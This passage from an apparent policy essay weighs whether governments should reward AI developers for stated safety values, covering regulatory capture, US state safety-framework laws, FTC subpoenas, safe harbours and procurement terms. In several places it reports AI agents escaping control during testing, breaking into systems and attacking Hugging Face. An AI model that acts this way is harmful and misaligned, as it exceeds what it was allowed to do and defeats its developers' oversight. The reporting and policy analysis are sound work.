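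*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. One mechanism was "ethics washing", in which a company presents itself as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which is closer to Sacks's argument than to Anthropic's.

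These counts can't show how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. They took a quarter of the articles from a collection about capture and the rest from a single news agency. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion.

### Who can earn favour

Favour is easiest to earn for companies that already have it. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to acquire, from fixed characteristics such as their past record. A new developer can adopt an excellent testing policy this month, but it can't acquire three years of public contracts or a history of working with AISI. If officials reward a long record, they will mostly reward companies that started early.

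An early lead can then grow, because a developer whose government contacts help it win a pilot can cite that experience in its next bid. This can happen without anyone behaving improperly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. For example, a large company can wait out a slow security clearance more easily than a small one.

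The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, uses an old comparison from economics called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. Today's Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are established companies that gain when rules raise their rivals' costs. A safety-first developer can be both. Its sincerity may make officials less likely to check who else would benefit from its proposals.

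Entrenchment matters more for smaller companies that adapt existing models for hospitals or benefits offices than it does at the top of the market, where computing costs keep out almost everyone anyway. These smaller companies could compete for public contracts on quality, but a preference for famous names would put them at a disadvantage.

### Policing a partner

A minister who has praised a developer as responsible has something to lose if a regulator later finds that it was careless. The government may also depend on the developer by then. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research finding that regulators who become too sympathetic to an industry risk becoming lenient, and that partnerships can make public agencies dependent on AI companies. Officials may also enjoy the association. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said elected officials seek proximity to "the cool tech CEO".

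The visible evidence from AI is more reassuring than this suggests. AISI published its unflattering results for Mythos 5 despite Britain's memorandum with Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic faced formal questions despite signing the European code. But AISI is not a regulator and was not deciding whether to punish anyone, and lenient enforcement is hard to detect. Reluctance to act against favoured firms is better documented in workplace safety, where American inspectors were slow to remove sites from their programme for exemplary employers.

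### When governments change their minds

Favour based on values lasts only as long as the people in power like those values. Anthropic had much of it in the summer of 2025. In a statement that October, Amodei mentioned the defence agreement and a deal with the General Services Administration to offer Claude across the federal government for $1. By then Sacks had attacked the company. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials and senators on 4 December to repair the relationship. Less than three months later, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude.

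All of this happened under one president, so an election is not the only risk. The administration's policy on AI safety changed too. In April 2026, Axios reported that Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. By May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was discussing government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that its officials had mocked. A developer that had changed its public positions to please the administration in 2025 would have had to change them again.

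This uncertainty reduces the value of any reward. In the earlier example, the careful developer accepted a cost of 10 in return for a favour worth 30. If the next government has only a one-in-four chance of honouring the favour, it is worth 7.5 on average, and even the careful developer has no financial reason to sign. If the next government is equally likely to honour the favour or to impose a penalty of 40 for the same commitment, the average value is minus 5. The developers that still sign will be those that would have kept the commitment without a reward.

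Developers also have a reason to describe their values in terms that suit the government of the day. In the same statement, Amodei praised Trump's AI plan, endorsed remarks by Vice President JD Vance and noted that Anthropic had hired Republicans as well as Democrats. He may have been sincere, and a company under attack is entitled to point out where it agrees with its critics. But the statement reflected who held power in Washington more than how carefully Anthropic tested its models.

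## What can a government rely on besides stated values?

Officials can rely more on a developer's promise if there is a penalty for breaking it. Some American states have begun to set such penalties by law. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require an outside audit.

### Three state laws on safety frameworks

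California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, explains that companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can then check their claims. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

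All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
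| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities. In New York, a new office in the state's financial regulator will help administer the law. The regulator will publish a report every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

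### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A developer still writes its own framework under SB 53. It chooses which capabilities to guard against and how, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version. But the law requires it to "write, implement" and publish the framework, according to the bill digest reproduced by CalMatters. A developer that publishes a safeguard and then skips it has broken state law, even though no law required that particular safeguard.

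The first public dispute over this came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that level and OpenAI did not appear to have applied the safeguards. OpenAI answered that a model needed them only if it could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

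Under SB 53, the state attorney general can investigate the alleged breach and seek a penalty, whereas a year earlier the dispute would have been only about a company's web page. The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because OpenAI's best defence was that its text was unclear. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law sets such a low "floor". A company has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until changing it.

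A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may not be enforceable this way.

The penalties are small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million as the bill progressed. They also weakened its ban on false or misleading statements by exempting those made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption is sensible for honest mistakes about an uncertain technology, but it makes exaggeration harder to punish.

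### What incident reports and audits can show

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did so voluntarily. Lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, for example, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would make no difference for incidents the law doesn't cover.

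Officials can judge a company's regulatory proposal on its wording without deciding why the company made it. On 21 August, with ten days of California's legislative session left, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models still in training or testing. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is possible, but the change would also have covered the kind of incident OpenAI had just had.

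Incident reports show what went wrong and how quickly a developer noticed, but not which developer is safest. Some useful evidence is also not public. In California, developers must give the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the office keeps the summaries confidential.

Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complies with its own framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company. The developer must also publish a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document their safeguards to making them show that the safeguards work as intended.

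The audit still measures a developer against its own promises. Suppose developer A promises to test its models for four dangers and tests for three, while B promises to test for one and does so. A fails the audit and B passes, although A tested for more dangers. The state may also publish a list of compliant developers, according to the state senate's Republican group (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). That list could easily become a favour, since a public buyer might prefer the companies on it. Anyone using the list would need to read the developers' frameworks as well as their audit results.

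Even so, an audit can show whether a company follows its published framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification, California will be able to enforce its law only in fairly blatant cases. The Midas Project's complaint supports this, because outsiders could see that OpenAI hadn't mentioned certain safeguards but couldn't check what the company had actually done.

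### When a safety claim misleads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a developer without a special AI law because Congress has already given it power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

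Specific claims carry a legal weight that general ones lack. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model in a sealed environment, investigators can compare the claim with its records, which they can't do with a claim that it cares deeply about humanity. An official choosing between two developers can therefore trust the one that makes precise public claims a little more, because it faces a greater legal risk if those claims are false.

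The FTC began investigating AI developers in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could use these to compare what each company told customers with what the company knew at the time. The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more about the investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

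On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name the companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) links the demand to Anthropic's warning to investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. The timing looks bad for an administration that had tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency that February. But Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by its models, which would give any consumer agency a good reason to ask questions. A subpoena is a way of collecting evidence, and no one has yet shown that Anthropic's claims are deceptive.

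States have similar powers and have used them faster. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its cover, not SB 53.

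Bonta is suing OpenAI over its stated values. The complaint alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies while doing so. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether the company misled anyone. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and heavily redacted letters. If that is true, even a prosecutor with legal powers can struggle to get the full list of incidents, and a ministry relying on a friendly memorandum would be much less likely to get it.

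Deception law works slowly and usually after the damage is done. Claims Journal (2025) noted that the FTC had been examining OpenAI's chatbot under consumer law since 2023. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop and then seek fines if the company disobeys. A developer that makes no safety claims has little to fear from this part of the law, however careless it is.

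### Legal protection in return for outside checks

A safe harbour rule protects a company from some legal claims if the company meets set conditions. Unlike a fine, it gives a developer a reason to volunteer for scrutiny. Two American bills have tested how much protection to offer and for what.

An early version of SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, would have allowed state-approved private bodies to certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a safety advocacy group, sponsored the bill.

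The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would have tied legal protection to disclosure rather than stated values. It would have shielded a developer from civil claims over mistakes its product made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it. In return, the developer would have had to publish technical documentation and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and update them within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered fault. A developer that acted recklessly would have lost the protection. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law.

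The main objection to both bills is that legal liability already gives developers a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a £500 million claim, an expected cost of £10 million a year. A safeguard that costs £4 million a year and halves the risk would save the developer £5 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If a certificate blocks every such claim, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, and it will buy the safeguard only if the certifier requires it.

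Supporters have good reasons to want certification, but those reasons don't require a complete shield from liability. They can argue that courts are poor judges of new technology and act only after someone is hurt, while a certifier can demand a safeguard in advance. Liability also deters less than the example suggests when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Even so, the law could let a certified developer start with the advantage in court and still lose if the victim proves carelessness.

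Disclosure is a weaker basis for protection than certification. Under the RISE Act, a developer could have published an accurate account of a poorly tested model and kept its legal protection, and an injured patient would have had to seek compensation from the doctor. Doctors could at least have read the documentation, but few would have had the time or knowledge to judge it.

Newsom signed a version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to assess AI systems, and Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and other accounts of the signed law don't mention any protection from lawsuits, so California seems to have dropped that reward from the bill but kept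 the outside checks.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which assess the internal controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state to recognise this kind of independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

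Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they create a Californian auditing system while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) objects that such laws go out of date almost immediately and that testing may be too expensive or even impossible.

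Verification can be expensive. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the work used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI processing. OpenAI paid for the tokens. This doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings, but a verifier that needs money from the company it is investigating is not fully independent. If developers choose their own verifiers, strict ones may also lose customers to lenient ones. A state could reduce both problems by charging all large developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself.

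### Putting a promise into a contract

When a government buys something, it can set its own terms with the supplier. In Britain and the EU, those terms must relate to the product or service, but they can still cover a lot.

A government can use a contract to hold a developer to its safety promises as they stood on a given date, which is useful if the developer later weakens them. Suppose a health ministry signs a contract on 1 March 2027 and attaches the developer's safety framework as it stood that day. If the developer weakens the framework in June, the ministry can still hold it to the March version for the model it bought. But frameworks contain many aims, and attaching a document that describes a goal as "not a hard commitment" doesn't turn the goal into a duty. The ministry has to pick out the promises it cares about and write that the developer "must" keep them. The contract should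 also let the ministry accept a later version, in case the developer improves the framework.

A second term gives the ministry, or testers it names, access to each new version of the model before staff start using it. They should test it with the settings and filters that staff will have. These tests show how that version behaves on the ministry's work, but not how the developer handles more powerful models in its own laboratory, where the 2026 break-ins began.

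The supplier should also have to give notice, say 30 days, before it changes the model, its filters or the usage policy. Without notice, the ministry could test one product in March and be using a different one in April. Notice depends on the supplier's honesty, so the ministry could also ask the model the same set of questions every week to catch unannounced changes.

Finally, the ministry needs a right to end the contract without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms or the model fails its tests. That right is of little use if ending the contract would close a hospital's appointment system for months. The ministry can make its threat to leave believable by keeping its data in a form other suppliers can use and by testing a second supplier's model every year.

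Even a well-drafted contract has limits. Patients harmed by the model would usually have to rely on other laws, because they are not parties to the contract. A contract also can't override the supplier's home government, as Britain's difficulties over American models showed in 2026. The ministry could at least stop paying if it lost access.

### A five-part test for favour

These tools suggest five conditions that a government could apply before it favours any developer:

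- The favour rests on something the developer does.
- People outside the developer and the ministry can check that it did it.
- Every developer that does the same can get the same favour.
- The government can withdraw the favour if the conduct stops.
- Regulators and prosecutors treat the developer as they would any other.

In an invented case, a science ministry wants to name a developer called Halden as its "trusted AI partner" for five years. Halden would get time on the national supercomputer, a launch event with the minister and a promise that the regulator will settle any problems informally. In return, it would affirm its commitment to responsible AI and work closely with the government's testers. The draft agreement fails every part of the test, but the ministry could repair it.

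| Condition | First draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Halden affirms its commitment to responsible AI | Halden gives testers every new model 30 days before release |
| Outside checks | The partners review progress in private | Testers publish the date they received each model and their main findings |
| Open to all | The ministry invites only Halden | Any developer that gives the same access can apply, and a published rule divides the computing time |
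| Withdrawal | The partnership lasts five years | Computing time comes in six-month instalments |
| Enforcement | The regulator settles problems informally | The regulator is not involved in the agreement |

If Halden releases four models in a year and gives the testers only ten days with the last one, the ministry can hold back the next instalment until Halden complies, without having to judge whether Halden is sincere. The minister can still attend the launch, but it would be wiser to praise Halden for opening its models to testers than to call it a responsible company, because the first statement will still be true if the regulator later finds a fault.

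Halden can pass the test without being safe. Its models could do badly in every trial and it would still qualify for computing time, because the agreement rewards access rather than results. The ministry could add a minimum score, but developers would then have a reason to hide their worst models from the testers. For a research partnership, rewarding access is probably better.

### Where the test is too strict

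Sometimes a government has to choose before anyone has good evidence. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Suppose criminals are using AI to attack hospitals, and two developers offer defensive models that no outsider has tested. The ministry can't wait a year for audits. It may reasonably start with the developer that has the better reputation, since reputation is weak evidence but better than none.

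When a government knows little about a developer's conduct, it should keep the favour small and short. It could protect one group of hospitals for 60 days while testers examine both models, then choose again when the results arrive. Its power to withdraw the favour matters more in this situation, but it also has to use that power, which is harder once hospital staff have learned the system.

Outside checks aren't always possible either. A defence ministry can't publish the results of tests on secret systems, but it can let inspectors from another department or a parliamentary committee see them. Opening an offer to everyone is pointless if only one developer has the necessary model, and testers may have time for only three companies when eight apply. In either case the ministry can publish its reasons for limiting the offer and set a date for reopening it. A company that builds a data centre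 will want more certainty than a six-month agreement provides. The ministry can give the company a long lease or a fixed electricity price on the same terms as any other builder, and keep the AI partnership separate.

New developers have no past conduct to reward, so officials should also count conduct that a newcomer can begin immediately, such as giving testers access to its first model.

The government has least reason to relax the fifth condition. An emergency may justify buying an untested product, but it doesn't justify promising the seller that nobody will investigate if the product hurts someone. A complete safe harbour fails the test for the same reason, even if certification is strict and open to every developer. A rule that only gives the certified developer an initial advantage in court comes much closer to passing, because an injured person can still sue and win.
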